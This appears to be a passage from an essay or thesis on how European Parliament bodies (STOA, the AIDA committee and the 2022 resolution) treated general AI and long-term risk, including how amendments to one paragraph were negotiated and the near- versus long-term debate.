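Members of the Parliament had considered the subject before STOA published its 2018 collection. Mady Delvaux, who drafted the 2017 resolution on robotics, warned in her first version that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's control over its creation and perhaps humanity's survival. The adopted resolution kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. According to *Artificial intelligence is revolutionising our future* (Kuljanic and Lipp, 2020), STOA's first foresight project, on the ethics of robots and similar systems, contributed to the resolution.

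In October 2020 the Parliament adopted three more resolutions on AI, about ethics, intellectual property and liability. The European Parliamentary Research Service's summary of them covers topics such as transparency, the ownership of inventions and who pays for damage, but does not mention general AI. This is only weak evidence about the resolutions themselves, because a short summary can easily omit a paragraph.

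The Parliament's next major text on AI came from the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which the Parliament had decided to set up in June 2020. The committee's tasks included defining the EU's medium-term and long-term objectives, so general AI fell within its remit. *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (Bertuzzi, 2022) reported that the committee finished its work by adopting a report in March 2022. The full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The resolution has a paragraph on general AI, but the summary in its legislative database entry, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, does not mention the subject.

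That paragraph changed a good deal from its first version, which Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, wrote for the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021). He argued that many fears about AI rest on hypothetical concepts such as general AI, superintelligence and the singularity, which could in theory shift power from humans to machines that "break free from human control". He added that there were significant doubts about whether such AI was even possible with our technologies and scientific laws. The remark about scientific laws is odd, since human brains obey the same laws and are generally intelligent.

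Voss then described the vast majority of AI systems in use as almost or completely free of risk, and concluded that public debate should focus more on AI's potential. He used the word "existential" for other dangers, namely foreign espionage and disinformation, and Europe's decline as a technological power, which he feared could make the EU a "digital colony" of China, the United States and other states.

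Some of Voss's account of AI clearly came from STOA. He listed Boucher's June 2020 study among his sources and divided AI into the same waves. Boucher had called AI an umbrella term for technologies with "little more in common than" their apparent intelligence, and Voss used the same words but ended the sentence differently. He also called general AI "speculative AI". Neither he nor the committee, in its final report, listed the 2018 collection. A member who followed up the sources would have found Boucher's pages on runaway AI, but Häggström's essay only through Boucher's reference to it.

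### Four groups amend one paragraph

Members from four political groups wanted to change Voss's paragraph, according to the European Parliament's file of amendments. The Left wanted to delete it, and the Greens wanted it to start with harms AI had already caused, such as racial and sex discrimination.

In their proposed change, Voss and 16 colleagues from his own group called it improbable that intelligent machines would endanger humanity, but considered it prudent to invest in research, monitoring and precautionary measures. This is a sensible way to treat an unlikely but very serious risk. It is close to Boucher's argument that extreme outcomes deserve some preparation, and it gave the Parliament something specific to ask for.

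Nine Socialists and Democrats, including STOA's chair, Eva Kaili, accepted that general AI was not foreseeable in the near future. But they wanted the Parliament to note that several AI experts thought slightly improved versions of existing machine learning systems, with more data and computing power, might be able to replace human intellectual abilities in a wide range of tasks. In a separate amendment, the same members said that leading research institutions were now aiming for multi-purpose systems, which would bring new opportunities and risks. They cited work from Stanford University on foundation models.

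This was the route to general AI that Boucher had left off his list. It has held up much better than Voss's doubts.

Little of this survived the negotiations. The final text, which the European Parliament (2022) published in the EU's Official Journal, still describes the fears as based on hypothetical concepts. It also keeps the doubts but no longer calls them "significant". The paragraph no longer mentions machines escaping human control, only a theoretical possibility that machine intelligence could outperform human intelligence in many areas. It ends by asking legislators to address the risks of present AI, because discrimination already occurs. The Greens and the Socialists and Democrats had proposed a similar ending. The paragraph omits the proposals for research and monitoring and the experts' view about scaling up existing systems.

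The paragraph before it states that AI can still only solve clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition. This was out of date by May 2022, when GPT-3 was almost two years old and the Parliament's own researchers had discussed it.

A resolution of the whole Parliament, which carries more political weight than any STOA study, therefore mentioned general AI, but only to introduce another subject. Voss's version contrasted it with AI's benefits, and the final text contrasts it with discrimination. Neither explains why anyone worries about general AI.

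Members did better on catastrophic conflict. In the final report, the European Parliament warned that AI used improperly and without oversight in military command centres or missile launch facilities could escalate an "automated reciprocal conflict". The committee also pointed out that using AI in energy grids, hospitals and the food chain creates new vulnerabilities, a point that helps fill the gap STOA left on digital attacks.

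General AI does not appear by name in the account of the research service's September 2021 roundtable either, although the event was about how AI would change humanity. Papunen reports that half of the respondents to an audience poll agreed, at least somewhat, that AI was causing the deepest and fastest shift people had ever experienced. The speakers did discuss GPT-3, as evidence that machines can be creative. Kaili gave the keynote, and Marcus Scheuren, then the head of AIDA's secretariat, moderated the panel. Scheuren took over the Scientific Foresight Unit the following year.

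The same few people took part in STOA, AIDA and the roundtable, and AIDA relied on STOA's studies. If all three treated general AI as a side issue, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

### Legislation, committees and the pandemic

STOA staff described how much legislation mattered to their work. In July 2020 Kuljanic and Lipp wrote that AI ranked very high on the EU's agenda, citing the number of AI files in progress in the Parliament. In the spring of 2021, *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies* (García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues, 2021) described a STOA workshop on ethics as a response to the coming proposal for the AI Act. The advisory board then spent its June meeting on the Act.

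There is good evidence that the legislative calendar influenced STOA's programme. We can only infer that it pushed out general AI, and some of the evidence points the other way. Boucher's June 2020 study, which has the longest discussion of general AI in the table, came out just as the Commission's consultation on its white paper closed. The notes on dementia and blockchain had no obvious connection to the Act. Legislators writing a law that is meant to last also have a reason to ask where the technology is going, and the draft Act led a participant in the advisory board's meeting to raise general-purpose AI.

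Committees also influenced what STOA studied. In the January 2021 edition of the repository, STOA describes its task as identifying "long-term, strategic policy options" useful to committees. The battlefield study began with a subcommittee's request, but no comparable request for a study of general AI is known. A lack of demand is therefore a plausible explanation, but this is an inference, because the repository lists what the panel published, not what members proposed or the panel rejected.

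The AIDA amendments complicate this explanation. By the winter of 2021–22, members of the Parliament's two largest groups had signed proposals on general AI. One of them was Kaili, who had proposed the ethics study to the panel and could have proposed one on general AI. Perhaps the interest came too late to affect work published by 2022, since a large study can take more than a year. Signing an amendment also takes much less effort than seeing a project through.

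The pandemic is the weakest explanation. It took up some of STOA's attention, as four of the nine notes from 2020 are about Covid-19, and Kuljanic and Lipp put health first in their overview of STOA's work on AI. But none of the 16 studies mentions the pandemic in its title, and the other five notes from 2020 are on unrelated subjects. A note called "What if AI became more intelligent than people?" would have suited the series well. The pandemic also cannot explain STOA's choices in 2019, or why there was no such note in 2021, when the repository lists no notes on Covid-19.

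### Authors and their views

The choice of author explains more. In the March 2019 briefings, Boucher included general AI and Kritikos did not. Their subjects partly explain this, since a survey of techniques leads more naturally to future techniques than a survey of legal problems does. But Kritikos also had opportunities to discuss general AI and used them for other questions.

The contractors specialised in the subjects STOA hired them to study. Koene's team, for example, knew about accountability and wrote about it. A different team might have added a chapter on more capable systems, though this is a guess. People hired to study deepfakes have little reason to discuss superintelligence. The contractors' expertise does not explain why STOA never ordered a study of general AI, because the panel chose the subjects. Boucher's interest in general AI also varied, since he left it out of his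 2021 note on metaphors.

Another possible explanation is that STOA's staff considered speculative AI a distraction from present harms, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the summary of his June 2020 study for the European Parliament, Boucher wrote that some utopian and dystopian scenarios might contribute to cycles of hype. In the same sentence, he called them an opportunity to prepare for more moderate trends and to reflect on what people want from the technology. Kuljanic and Lipp introduced the 2018 collection with a remark about public opinion, hopes and fears, which makes the collection sound less like technical analysis than it was. But they also wrote that members needed to know about AI's long-term impacts.

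It is well documented that the staff separated speculative AI from current AI. There is no good evidence that they tried to keep speculative AI out of STOA's work, and one of them wrote most of what STOA published on it. The clearest attempts to move the discussion from general AI to present harms came from politicians, in the AIDA amendments.

The most likely explanation is that Boucher had already covered general AI in June 2020, and a small unit has little reason to produce the same overview again a year later. The AI Act and requests from committees then provided plenty of narrower subjects, and nobody on the panel seems to have pressed for a separate study. This account is also largely an inference, but it fits the dates better than an explanation based on the pandemic, and it does not assume that anyone was hostile to the subject.

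### Near-term and long-term concerns

While STOA was publishing this work, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to divide concerns about AI into near-term and long-term ones. People who worked on problems such as bias and privacy had formed one camp, and people who worked on much more capable future systems another. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought both camps were missing the connections between their subjects. For example, decisions about today's systems affect which systems come next, and research on making AI transparent and reliable can be useful to both camps.

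Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone took the criticism further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), arguing that the two labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they would be. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. A swarm of cheap armed drones could kill people soon and its effects would be extreme, even though it would require no great advance in AI. Biased parole algorithms already exist, and their effects are well documented but less extreme.

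This criticism only partly applies to Boucher's division, because it separates technology that exists from technology that does not, rather than the near future from the distant future. But he did not apply it consistently. The summary of his 2020 study describes the speculative issues as "longer-term" and dependent on developments that might never happen, which combines three of the four questions. He counts runaway AI as speculative because no such machine exists, but employment forecasts mainly because the evidence for them is poor.

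A drawback of the division is that some important subjects do not fit on either side. Large general-purpose models were one such subject in 2021, because they were a current technology but their effects were very uncertain and possibly enormous. Van Huijstee and colleagues described GPT-3 without connecting it to general AI. The Socialists and Democrats' amendments were about this connection, and the remark about general-purpose AI at the advisory board's meeting was partly about it.

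Boucher did sometimes connect the present and long-term problems he had separated. He treated the loss of human autonomy as an extension of ordinary overuse of AI, the kind of connection Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to look for. The AIDA committee made a similar point about present systems when it warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and lose the chance to practise their skills.

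The criticism applies more strongly to the AIDA resolution's paragraph on general AI, which moves from doubts about future machines to the harm that present ones do, as if legislators had to choose which to address. They can often address both, because a regulator with the staff, computers and legal power to examine a model for discrimination already has much of what it needs to test the same model for dangerous abilities.
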